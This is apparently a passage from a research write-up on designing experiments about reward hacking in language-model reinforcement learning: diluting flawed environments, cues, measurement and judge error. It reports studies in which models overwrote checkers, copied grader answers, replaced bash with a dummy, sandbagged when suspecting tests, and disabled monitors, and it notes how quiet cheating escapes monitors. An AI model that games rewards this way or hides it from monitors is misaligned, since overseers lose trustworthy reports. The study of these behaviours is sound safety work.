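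Dilution therefore changes the spacing of hackable environments as well as the number of sound tasks around them. Spacing could matter, since Clarke and colleagues found that a backdoor weakened once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. To check, the experimenter can add a run of the 32-of-512 mixture that puts four hackable environments in every fourth step and none in the others. Those steps then look like the steps in the 32-of-128 mixture. If bunching brings the hack rate back to the level of the smaller mixture, the spacing explains the effect of dilution.

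The number of attempts per environment should be the same in all runs. Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier, presumably because the model is more likely to find a rare hack by chance.

The learning rate can matter as much as the mixture. In the same experiments, the usual rate was 0.00007. Runs at 0.00003 apparently never reached onset. Their simulated onset times matched the real ones exactly, as happens when every run ends without onset and the team records the last step instead. Li and colleagues saw a similar contrast when all 64 problems shared a wrong answer. During training, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001, and by 60 points at 0.003.

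The comparison between mixtures was more consistent. Li and colleagues tried 11 combinations of training method and learning rate. In 10 of them, wrong answers did better when more problems accepted them, and in the other, training broke down. Changing the learning rate may therefore have a large effect on *a* in the regression without changing the signs of *b* and *c*.

Many recipes lower the learning rate during training, so runs of different lengths can have different rates at the same step. With fixed passes, a run with N = 2,048 takes 16 times as many steps as one with N = 128. At step 80 the short run may have finished its schedule while the long one is still near its maximum rate. A constant rate after a short warm-up avoids this. Souly and colleagues took the same precaution when they poisoned three Pythia checkpoints from different points in pretraining, because the later checkpoints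 would have had lower learning rates under the original schedule. With equal rates, all three learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, however much clean text they had already seen.

Changing only the order of the training problems can delay the onset of hacking by as much as a large change in the mixture. Deng and colleagues trained on the same problems in eight orders. Hacking began 96.6% later on average in the four orders they designed to delay it than in the four ordinary ones. If onset time is inversely proportional to exposure, halving the hackable share would cause about the same delay. When easy problems came first, hacking started earlier than in many of the other orders, possibly because the hard problems then come together at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

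An unlucky training order can produce an effect that looks like dilution. In the Llama fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues, 20 poisoned examples were enough to install a backdoor when they came at the start of training, but not at the end. Fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end when less clean training came before them. The team has no good explanation for this. In a grid of hackable environments, a large mixture whose flawed environments happened to come late might therefore seem safer than it is. Each run needs a new random order, with the flawed environments spread evenly through it.

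### A design for a small budget

Three mixtures are enough to include two points from each sweep. The mixtures 32 of 128 and 32 of 512 have the same H, 32 of 512 and 128 of 512 have the same N, and 32 of 128 and 128 of 512 have the same share. With 16 environments and 16 attempts per environment in each step, they could run as follows:

| Mixture | Share | Steps | Passes | Hackable episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
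| 32 of 128 | 25% | 320 | 40 | 20,480 |
| 32 of 512 | 6.25% | 1,280 | 40 | 20,480 |
| 128 of 512 | 25% | 320 | 10 | 20,480 |

All three runs end with the same number of hackable episodes, so if only exposure mattered, their final hack rates would be the same. The models trained on 32 of 128 and 32 of 512 have both made 640 attempts at each of the same 32 flawed environments. If the 32-of-512 model hacks less, then the sound tasks have done more than slow down its exposure. If the model trained on 128 of 512 hacks more than the one trained on 32 of 128, then the wider range of flaws has increased hacking beyond the effect of exposure.

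The run with 32 of 512 also needs a test at step 320. Comparing that result with the final result for 32 of 128 shows what a developer with a fixed computing budget would gain from the extra sound tasks. If the diluted run shows less hacking at step 320 but catches up by step 1,280, dilution has only delayed the hacking.

A fourth run with 512 sound environments and no hackable ones would show how often the model tries the hack when hacking never earns a reward. This run can't go into the regression, because zero has no logarithm, but the experimenter needs it to tell how much of the hacking comes from training on hackable environments.

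The experiment needs only modest compute with a small model. Deng and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-0.6B averaged about 18 steps per GPU-hour on A100 chips, so one repeat of the three mixtures would take roughly 110 GPU-hours. Their simulator could reduce the compute further if it also works for mixtures that include sound tasks, but this hasn't been shown, because every problem in their set had a loophole. After fitting on ten runs of the small model, it predicted the median onset in a larger one with an average error of 11.3%.

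The run with 32 of 128 should come first, because it is short and the model encounters flaws four times as often as in the run with 32 of 512. If the model hardly hacks by the end, the diluted run will probably show nothing either. If it hacks almost every time by step 50, all three runs are likely to end with hack rates near 100%. In either case, the experimenter should adjust how often the model tries the hack at the start of training, then repeat this run before starting the longer one.

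## Whether sound tasks counteract hacking, and how to choose them

Sound tasks can counteract hacking as well as take up training time, because GRPO can penalize hacks that fail in them. But if a model recognizes the flawed tasks and hacks only in those, GRPO has no hacks to penalize in the sound ones.

### How a cue undoes dilution

A cue is any feature that is more common in hackable tasks than in sound ones, such as one supplier's formatting or an unusually short list of tests. Suppose 1% of environments are hackable, and a cue appears in 90% of the hackable ones and 1% of the sound ones. The probability that a task with the cue is hackable is then

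(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48

For the developer with 40 flawed environments among 4,000, the cue appears in 36 flawed tasks and about 40 sound ones. Hacking every task succeeds 1% of the time, but hacking only the cued tasks succeeds almost half the time. By the payoff argument, hacking the cued tasks earns more reward than attempting them honestly whenever honest attempts succeed less than 48% of the time.

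Adding sound tasks still lowers this figure, but slowly. With 400 environments, 91% of cued tasks are hackable, and a tenfold dilution only cuts that share to 48%. Getting it down to 5% would take about 68,000 environments. If the cue never appears in a sound task, dilution doesn't lower the share at all.

The developer's purchase could easily create such a cue. Suppose the 3,600 new environments come from another supplier and look different from the original 400. A model that can tell the two batches apart still faces a 10% hackable share in the old batch.

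The model must first learn the cue, and sound tasks can help it do so. If a hack works only when the cue is present, training rewards the model for telling the two cases apart. Clean number lists taught a model the trigger in much the same way in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues. Sound tasks may therefore teach a model when to hack instead of teaching it not to. The outcome probably depends on whether the hack dies out before the model learns the cue.

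### When a sound task penalizes a hack

Even without a cue, most sound tasks don't train the model against hacking on a given visit. Under GRPO, a sound task lowers the probability of a hack only if its group of attempts contains both a hack and a success. If no attempt succeeds, every advantage is zero. If no attempt hacks, there is no hack to discourage, though the group can still make the model better at honest work.

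Let h be the share of attempts that hack and s the success rate of the honest ones. In a group of eight, the probability of at least one hack and at least one success is

1 − (1 − h)⁸ − (1 − (1 − h)s)⁸ + ((1 − h)(1 − s))⁸

| Share of attempts that hack | Honest success 1% | Honest success 20% | Honest success 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 6% | 8% |
| 10% | 4% | 44% | 57% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 15% | 49% |

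Sound tasks seldom correct a hack while it is rare, and they become less useful once hacking dominates, because the model then makes few honest attempts that could succeed. Sound tasks that the model solves only 1% of the time hardly ever correct hacking at all. Diluting a mixture with very hard tasks therefore mostly delays hacking.

Sound tasks don't correct some hacks even when the model solves the task. A model that copies leaked answers can't attempt that hack where nothing has leaked. Adding a hack to an honest solution doesn't reduce the reward in a sound task unless the developer penalizes it. An agent that can inspect its surroundings may also find out during an attempt whether a hack will work. For example, it can search the version history for the answer and do the task honestly if it finds nothing, which takes only a few extra steps.

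### Training runs with both kinds of task

In an early experiment in 2024, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on about equal numbers of hackable and sound prompts. They trained it on high-scoring answers from GPT-4, which had been instructed to seek human approval. In this and related set-ups, the models hacked 1.3 to 2 times as often as the best baseline on datasets they were not trained on.

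In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models such as GPT-4.1 on about a thousand short dialogues in which the assistant games a stated grading method. The models then hacked in new settings, even when ordinary dialogues heavily diluted the hacking examples.

Neither result is much evidence about correction in reinforcement learning, because a model that imitates finished answers never tries a hack on a sound task and sees it fail. The dialogues in *School of Reward Hacks* also describe how the user will grade the answer, which gives the model an obvious cue.

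Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, only some of which were hackable. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. In one experiment, about 25% of the problems included the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number on 50% of the problems. The model learned to hack in both experiments.

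But in both experiments, the model could recognize the flawed problems. A leaked answer is visible in the prompt, and the other 75% of problems had no answer to copy, so they couldn't discourage copying. For the negative-number flaw, the team reworded the instructions to imitate data from different sources, which gave the model a cue. That cue matters because putting a minus sign in front of a correct answer would normally make it wrong on the sound problems. The experiments show that a model can learn to hack when only some problems are flawed, but they don't show what happens when it can't tell which ones are.

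*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of two hackable shares. The paper is about a method for preventing hacking, but it includes ordinary GRPO runs as baselines. The team trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game in which a model can rewrite its own checker. Before RL, fine-tuning on the game's original mix of honest and hacking examples had given the model a hack rate of 4.7%.

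When every prompt was hackable, the model learned to replace the checker in most of its attempts with one that always passes. Its performance collapsed in two of three runs, and its average success rate on a version without the loophole fell far below the starting level of about 60%. The team then made half of the prompts sound. These prompts stated that only the model's arithmetic expression counted and that changes to the test file would be ignored. The sound half let the model keep learning the game even when it hacked constantly on the other half, and its final success rate without the loophole was about as high as with the methods designed to prevent hacking.

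The sound prompts therefore protected the model's honest skill but did not stop the hack, probably because the instruction let the model tell sound prompts from flawed ones. It could then hack only the flawed prompts, where the hack always worked. If the model had been unable to tell them apart, a hack tried on every prompt would have worked only 50% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve about 60% of the problems honestly, so the payoff argument predicts that hacking would have become less common.

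Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, in six toy environments where half of the prompts were sound. In each environment, the two halves differed in a way the model could learn. In one, the model answered questions about cities, and words such as "indeed" and "actually" earned a bonus only if the city was in the Americas. In another, the same words earned a bonus only on sums above 1,000. Ordinary GRPO led to frequent hacking, but the team had tuned the environments until this happened. The runs therefore show that a half-sound mixture can fail, but they don't show that it usually will. In four of the six environments, the hack was adding a few words to the answer. The added words didn't lower the reward on sound prompts, so training on those prompts could not discourage the hack.

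In the most informative of the six, the model had to sort a list of numbers. On hackable prompts, copying the list unsorted earned a reward. The sound prompts originally included an instruction about the output format, which the model could use to recognize them. In a second version, the team removed the instruction, and the only difference left was that lists in sound prompts began with their largest number. The model didn't detect this difference and copied lists on both kinds of prompt.

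Sound tasks do not always correct an indiscriminate hack. Here, copying took over completely and the model never learned to sort. Sorting was hard for such a small model, so copying probably earned more on average even though it failed on half of the prompts. Once nearly every attempt was a copy, the groups no longer contained honest successes for GRPO to favour. Hiding the cue is therefore not enough unless the model can already do the sound tasks or learns them before the hack spreads.

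Sound tasks that counteract hacking at first may stop doing so if the model stops improving at them. Khalifa and colleagues observed that some models turned to hacking once their honest performance on Countdown-Code stopped improving, while others switched from correct solutions to hacks.

### How often the coin has to move

Research on video games is more encouraging. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded for reaching a coin, normally at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found that trained agents generally ran to the end of the level even when the coin was somewhere else. They had learned to go right, a shortcut that had always worked in training.

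The team then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it, even though the shortcut still worked in the other 98%. Moving it more often helped further. The levels with a moved coin correspond to sound tasks, because the shortcut fails in them.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin on the way, so coin collection alone doesn't measure this correction. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only with coins at the far right collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared their agents with one that treated the coin as invisible. An experiment on hacking needs a similar baseline to separate deliberate hacks from mistakes that happen to pass.

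Later work suggests that 2% isn't a general rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of corrective levels from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% corrective levels to teach the intended goal in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. Training much longer in the third game, which increased the number of corrective levels encountered but not their share, improved the result only slightly. This is some evidence that the share matters more than the number.

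The team gives a simple argument for a threshold. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and a share α of levels is corrective, an agent that follows the shortcut everywhere loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible reward can therefore settle on the shortcut whenever α ≤ ε, although the argument doesn't show that it will.

How badly the shortcut fails also matters. In a maze where Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around one corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. An agent that goes to the corner is already close to the cheese, so it loses little by the error. In CoinRun, by contrast, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. For the same reason, a sound task that gives partial credit to a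 failed hack is likely to correct hacking only weakly.

If 99% of a developer's training tasks are sound, the mixture has far more corrective tasks than any of these games needed. But the games were unusually favourable to correction, because going to the coin works in every level, so a capable agent gains nothing by recognizing the levels where the shortcut also works. In a hackable mixture, a model that can't solve most tasks honestly does better by hacking the flawed ones whenever it can recognize them, and adding sound tasks doesn't change that. The CoinRun result is good evidence about tasks that the model can do and whose flaws it can't recognize, but much weaker evidence about hard tasks with a cue that reveals the flaw.

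### Choosing the sound tasks

The best sound tasks for testing correction are patched twins of the hackable ones, with the same prompt and the same reward for honest solutions, but with the flaw fixed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a related pair of environments. The hackable one contains 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model can pass by exiting before they run or by hard-coding the expected outputs. The second version closes these loopholes and was used to train control models that don't hack. If the original tests are wrong, a twin for a dilution experiment also needs correct tests. Otherwise honest solutions fail along with the hacks, and the task can't favour either.

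In a grid with 2,048 tasks, the experimenter can choose at random which tasks get the flaw. Apart from the flaw, the remaining tasks then differ from the flawed ones only by chance, so there is no need for 15 or more twins of every flawed task. The exact patched twins of the flawed tasks can then serve as test tasks.

A second set of sound tasks, unrelated to the first, would test whether correction depends on how similar the sound tasks are to the flawed ones. If the flawed tasks are coding tasks with a replaceable checker, the second set could be mathematics problems that require only a numerical answer and have no checker for the model to overwrite. One run would combine 32 flawed tasks with 480 sound coding tasks, and another would combine the same 32 with 480 mathematics problems. Both runs would have a hackable share of 6.25% and the same number of hackable episodes at every step. Comparing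 their hack rates with that of an undiluted run after the same number of hackable episodes gives four possible results.

| With similar sound tasks | With unrelated sound tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No less hacking | No less hacking | Sound tasks only take up training time |
| Less hacking | No less hacking | Failed hacks on similar tasks discourage hacking |
| Less hacking | Less hacking | Other training weakens the hack in general |
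| No less hacking | Less hacking | Similar tasks have taught the model a cue |

The last result would match the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, in which closely related clean data brought out a backdoor but general instruction data didn't.

The sound tasks also have to match the hackable ones in difficulty. Suppose the model solves 10% of the hackable tasks honestly and can't tell the two kinds apart, so it tries the hack equally often on both, but never more than once per group. The share of tasks that must be hackable before GRPO favours the hack then depends strongly on how easy the sound tasks are.

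| Honest success on sound tasks | Hackable share above which hacking grows |
|---|---|
| 0% | Any share |
| 2% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 45% |

Even with the same model and the same flaws, the difficulty of the sound tasks would change the experiment's result. Dilution would appear to work at almost any realistic share if the sound tasks were easy, but at most to delay hacking if they were impossible.

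The effect of easy tasks would be smaller if the model tried to hack them less often, as most models did with easier games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. If the model tried the hack a quarter as often on sound tasks that it solved 80% of the time, the threshold would fall from 45% to about 17%, still well above the 10% for tasks of equal difficulty.

In several of the mixed experiments, the hackable tasks were probably harder than the sound ones. Wang and colleagues put their leaked answers only in Olympiad problems. In the addition environment of Ward and colleagues, all the hackable sums had four digits, and in another of their environments the hackable questions were open-ended while the sound ones were true-or-false. The extra difficulty would have made hacks more valuable and could also have served as a cue that a task was hackable.

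To match difficulty, the experimenter can measure how often the model solves the patched version of each task before training. Randomly assigning coding tasks to the flawed and sound groups then gives both groups similar success rates, and the experimenter can select unrelated tasks, such as mathematics problems, with the same distribution of success rates. These rates need checking again during training, because a model may improve faster at mathematics than at code.

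A developer who wants to suppress hacking, rather than measure dilution, might do better to choose sound tasks by the behavior they correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that repeat the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. In the game with cheese in the corner, agents trained this way learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were corrective, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. For language models, the equivalent would be to repeat sound tasks in which hacks fail and some honest attempts succeed.

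That approach depends on knowing what an honest attempt could achieve. In the most complex of the three games, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated what was achievable on each level from the agent's best result so far. The agent seldom did well on the corrective levels by chance, so the method underestimated how much the agent could improve on them. A sampler for language models would have the same problem with sound tasks that the model has never solved.

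Deng and colleagues used their simulator to pick out the problems that contributed most to hacking, and further training runs confirmed that acting on these predictions delayed hacking. The same method might identify which sound tasks reduce hacking on the flawed ones if it were fitted to runs that include sound tasks.

### Testing whether the model can tell them apart

Before training the model, the experimenter can look for cues by training a text classifier on equal numbers of hackable and sound prompts, then testing whether it can tell them apart on prompts it hasn't seen. If its accuracy is no better than 50%, the prompts probably contain no simple cue. A cue found in 90% of hackable tasks and 1% of sound ones would let it reach about 95% accuracy. But a classifier can miss a cue that the model finds, especially if it was trained on only a few dozen hackable tasks.

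A better test uses the model itself. At regular intervals during training, the experimenter gives the model the flawed tasks and their patched twins and counts how often it tries the hack on each, whether or not the hack works. The model shouldn't train on these attempts. If it tries the hack on a share h₁ of attempts at flawed tasks and h₀ of attempts at sound ones, the share of its hacks that fall on flawed tasks during training is

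f × h₁ / (f × h₁ + (1 − f) × h₀)

If 32 of 512 tasks are flawed and a model tries to hack 60% of both the flawed and the sound tasks, 6.25% of its attempts fall on flawed tasks, the same as f. If a second model also tries to hack 60% of the flawed tasks but only 5% of the sound ones, the share is 44%. The second model has found a cue that helps it tell the two kinds apart, and its hacks succeed about as often as if it hacked without a cue and 44% of the mixture were hackable.

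Testing only on the exact twins can miss a cue common to the whole batch of flawed tasks, such as their topic, because the twins share it. The test should therefore also include other sound tasks from the training mixture. A large difference in hack rate between the twins and these other tasks would suggest that the model is using such a cue.

The experimenter can also add a cue deliberately, by comparing a run that uses ordinary prompts with a second run in which every sound task states that changes to the checker have no effect, much as Ward and colleagues did. If dilution reduces hacking in the first run but not in the second, it works only while the model can't recognize the flawed tasks. If dilution fails in both runs, the hack rates on the twins and the other sound tasks can show whether the model found its own cue in the first run. If the model didn't find one, the sound tasks probably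 produced too few groups with both a hack and a success.

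## Measuring whether hacking has generalized

In a dilution experiment, the share of all attempts that earned reward by hacking is misleading, although it is the easiest figure to take from a training log. Adding sound environments lowers it even if the model's behavior doesn't change. A model that hacks in 80% of its attempts at hackable tasks has a mixture-wide hack rate of 40% when f is 50% and 4% when f is 5%.

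If p is the conditional hack rate, the mixture-wide rate is f × p, or p × H/N. Even if p were the same in all nine mixtures of the grid, so that neither H nor N affected the model, the logarithm of the mixture-wide rate would rise with ln H at a slope of 1 and fall with ln N at a slope of −1, as the share view predicts. The mixture-wide rate can also hide harm from dilution. If dilution raised p from 80% to 95%, the mixture-wide rate at f = 5% would be only 4.75%.

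The conditional hack rate avoids this error, but the experimenter shouldn't measure it on the training tasks. Models trained on small mixtures repeat each task more often, so they may only remember what worked on particular tasks. Every run should be tested on the same hackable tasks, which none of the runs trained on. The sampling settings should also match. Khalifa and colleagues found that, after training on Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose the most likely next token, but in 85.0% with ordinary random sampling.

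### From familiar flaws to new ones

The test closest to training uses new tasks that contain a flaw from training, and a model can hack most of them with a single trick. When Qwen2.5-7B always chose the most likely token, 99.97% of its hacks removed the check from `test.py`, a trick that works regardless of the numbers in the problem. A high hack rate on these tasks shows that the model has learned the trick, but not that it would look for another one.

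Held-out exploits test whether hacking has generalized. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, from inserting a particular string as a comment to altering the inputs from which the checker computes its expected answers. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the kinds and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS 20b each found about 35% of the unfamiliar exploits. Without the request, GPT-OSS 20b still used about 25% of them, while Qwen3-32B used fewer than 5%. An experimenter who tested only Qwen3-32B, without asking for hacks, would have seen little generalization and might have attributed that to the training mixture.

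These runs used supervised fine-tuning because Qwen models had learned to hack very slowly, if at all, in EleutherAI's reinforcement learning. The results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter (2026) strengthened one tendency at a time in several models and measured how their other tendencies changed. The side effects were similar across models trained with the same method but differed between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO.

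A held-out flaw tests generalization only if the hacks learned in training fail on it. Yudelson and Ivanov built one set of coding environments so that no single hack would work in all of them. GPT-OSS 120b got around this by replacing `bash`, the program that ran the test commands, with a dummy that always reported success. If a trick like this was learned in training and also works on the held-out flaw, a high hack rate shows only that the old trick still works. The experimenter should try every hack learned in training on the held-out tasks beforehand and keep only the tasks where they all fail.

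### Other kinds of task

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether hacking learned in their arithmetic game spread to ordinary programming. They gave the trained models Python exercises from the HumanEval benchmark, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. A language model judge flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers designed to pass them. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 4% before any training to 41% after reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Rates were lower on harder problems from the coding-practice site LeetCode, where Qwen2.5-7B reached 14%.

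Qwen2.5-7B overwrote the checker in the arithmetic game, but on HumanEval it hacked by writing expected answers into its code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models generalized a disposition to exploit rewards rather than a technique. Long practice on arithmetic may also have made the models worse at programming, so they resorted to fixed answers. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because in runs with a penalty for detected hacks, Qwen2.5-7B's share of hacks fell as the penalty grew, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode, although the arithmetic problems were the same. The 15% on HumanEval is still five times the share before training.

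Hacking doesn't always spread well to new tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS 20b on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. They then tested it on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a solution can pass only by cheating. The hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on short programming problems but only slightly on bug fixes in real projects. It also rose slightly on the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, such as writing a thank-you note that the grader scores by counting phrases like "grateful", but the model already hacked often on those tasks before training, which left less room for an increase.

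### Reward-seeking and broad misalignment

A model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering how its work is graded. Reward-seeking is the broader tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured it by changing those beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and similar documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users preferred ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

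gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both preferences and 100 percentage points for one that always follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership and with EU law in place of users. They applied it to two models that the non-profit Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. This training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS 120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the training had changed more than their use of those specific hacks.

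Reward-seeking can also grow when hacking hardly ever succeeds. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a report by OpenAI, describes how its o3 model reasoned about reward more and more often during part of its reinforcement learning, while successful hacks stayed very rare across the training environments. Højmark and colleagues tested early and late versions from the same training on a task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A dilution experiment therefore also needs to measure reward-seeking in its run without hackable environments, as a baseline.

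Broad misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour unrelated to earning reward, is the form of generalization furthest from training. Yudelson and Ivanov gave their two hacking models six tests of it, including tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. Scores were close to zero before and after training, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes disabled a monitor both before and after. Both models did become misaligned in separate supervised fine-tuning, so the low scores aren't due to a general immunity to misalignment.

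Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of hacks but only a weak drive to use them. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried one exploit and then stopped. In a maze task, they seldom looked for the file that defined the reward, though they could have found it. Yudelson and Ivanov also say their training may have been too weak to produce more than this. Anthropic had earlier found broad misalignment in models that learned to hack. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment.

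### Counting hacks

In Countdown-Code, where the true reward is exact, an attempt counts as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. This rule misses attempts in which the model solves the problem but also overwrites the checker, because their true reward is 1. Sound tasks don't discourage such attempts, so an experimenter who used the rule could overlook the hacks that remain after dilution.

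The solution is to score correctness and cheating separately, as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) does. In one of its tasks, the model had to extract certain record numbers from a large log. OpenAI's o3 found a file that held the grader's answers and copied them. The benchmark recorded the result as correct and the run as an exploit.

The opposite mistake is to count honest errors as hacks. In its reinforcement learning runs, EleutherAI measured hacking as the difference between the reward from a flawed checker and the reward from a secure one. Many of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy programs that the flawed checker accepted. If training on sound tasks made a model a better programmer, this difference would shrink even if the model hacked as often as before.

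*Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants flaws in text games so that a program can detect hacks automatically. The games include a simulated file system with, for example, a hidden file that contains the solution, or game code with a bug. The program records a hack whenever the model opens the solution or exploits the bug. Hacking rates depended heavily on the kind of flaw. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution but exploited bugs in 28% of sessions, while Grok 4.1 Fast opened the solution in 56.3% and exploited bugs in 32%. A test set with only one kind of flaw could therefore rank models in the wrong order. The method also misses any hack that the designers didn't plant, and it records a hack even if the model opens the solution but doesn't use it.

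Each session consisted of three games, and a session counted as hacked if the model hacked in any of them. A model that had an independent 10% chance of hacking in each game would hack in about 27% of sessions, so rates per session aren't comparable with rates per attempt. In longer sessions the games weren't independent, since a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

When a program can't recognize a hack, a reader has to judge the output, and that reader is usually another language model. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found this kind of judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. Less clear cases cause more disagreement. Khalifa and colleagues' judge agreed with human reviewers at 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

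Even a fairly good judge can make dilution look weaker than it is. Suppose the judge catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. A true hack rate of 40% then appears as 39%, but a true rate of 4% appears as 8.4%, so a tenfold reduction looks less than fivefold. If m is the measured rate, d the share of hacks that the judge catches and e the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags, the corrected rate is

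p = (m − e) / (d − e)

To estimate d and e, people have to check samples of both flagged and unflagged attempts. Thaman checked 50 of each and found three false alarms and no missed hacks. But with a sample of only 50, up to about 6% of unflagged attempts could still be hacks, which is large compared with the 0% to 13.9% exploit rates of models on the benchmark.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors with every model. Khursheed and colleagues trained some copies of GPT-OSS 20b to follow written principles, a method called character training, before training them to hack. Monitors then caught a smaller share of these copies' hacks than of those by a copy without character training. Models also differ in how openly they cheat. GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat" before a hack, while Yudelson and Ivanov never saw Kimi K2.5 announce one. A judge that relied on such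 statements would underestimate Kimi's hacking.

Failed hacks should count as well. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, first looked for hacking by o3 in runs with suspiciously high scores (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). When its staff then read every run in the three affected groups of tasks, they found far more hacking, because many attempts had failed.

The choice of denominator can also make dilution appear to reduce hacking when it doesn't. Khalifa and colleagues divided hacks by the number of solutions that passed the visible tests, so that a model that failed everything wouldn't appear honest. But sound tasks may teach a model to solve more problems honestly, which lowers this ratio even if the model hacks just as often. If 20 of 100 attempts are successful hacks, they make up half of the passes when 20 honest attempts also pass, but only a quarter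 when 60 do. Dividing by all attempts gives 20% in both cases. Also counting failed hacks addresses most of the original concern, because a weak model that tries to cheat no longer looks honest.

### Ability, inclination and suspicion

A model with a low hack rate may be unable to find hacks or may not be inclined to use them. EleutherAI's two prompts help separate these explanations. The hack rate when the prompt asks for a hack mainly reflects ability, while the rate when it doesn't ask also reflects inclination. Qwen3-32B was about as able to hack as GPT-OSS 20b but much less inclined to. If a model trained on a diluted mixture hacks less often when not asked to but just as often when asked, dilution has made it less inclined to hack without removing its knowledge of how. Later training on flawed tasks could then bring the hacking back quickly.

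*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a finer scale, with five versions of a prompt that range from asking the model to hack at every opportunity to saying that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack. An experimenter could use such a scale to find how much discouragement each model needs before it stops hacking.

A model's inclination to hack also depends on whether it can pass the task honestly. ImpossibleBench tasks can't be passed honestly, so they test whether a model hacks as a last resort. Training on sound tasks might make a model skilled enough to solve more tasks without hacking, but not change what it does when it is stuck. Thaman found that models with exploit rates near zero on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The test set should include both tasks the model can solve and tasks it can't, and the hack rate should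 be reported separately for each.

Models that suspect they are being tested may hide their tendency to hack. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, hacked far less when it was told in one line that the environment was a benchmark. Højmark and colleagues describe some models that noticed a conflict between the grader and the user, assumed it was a test and sided with the user. Suspicion can also grow during training. In OpenAI's report, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Diluted runs are longer when the number of passes is fixed, so a lower hack rate after dilution could partly be due to the model getting better at recognizing tests.

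The same model never voiced this suspicion on tests of its capabilities, which suggests that ordinary coding tasks are safer to test with than moral dilemmas. The experimenter can also repeat part of the test with an added line describing it as a benchmark. If the line changes one model's hack rate much more than another's, their rates without the line can't be compared fairly. Very small models probably don't have this problem.

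### Why the answer may depend on the measure

Dilution may affect familiar and unfamiliar hacks differently. This table shows invented hack rates for three mixtures trained for the same number of steps.

| Mixture | Share | New tasks with trained flaws | Held-out exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 128 | 6.25% | 60% | 5% |
| 32 of 512 | 6.25% | 60% | 20% |
| 8 of 512 | 1.56% | 20% | 5% |

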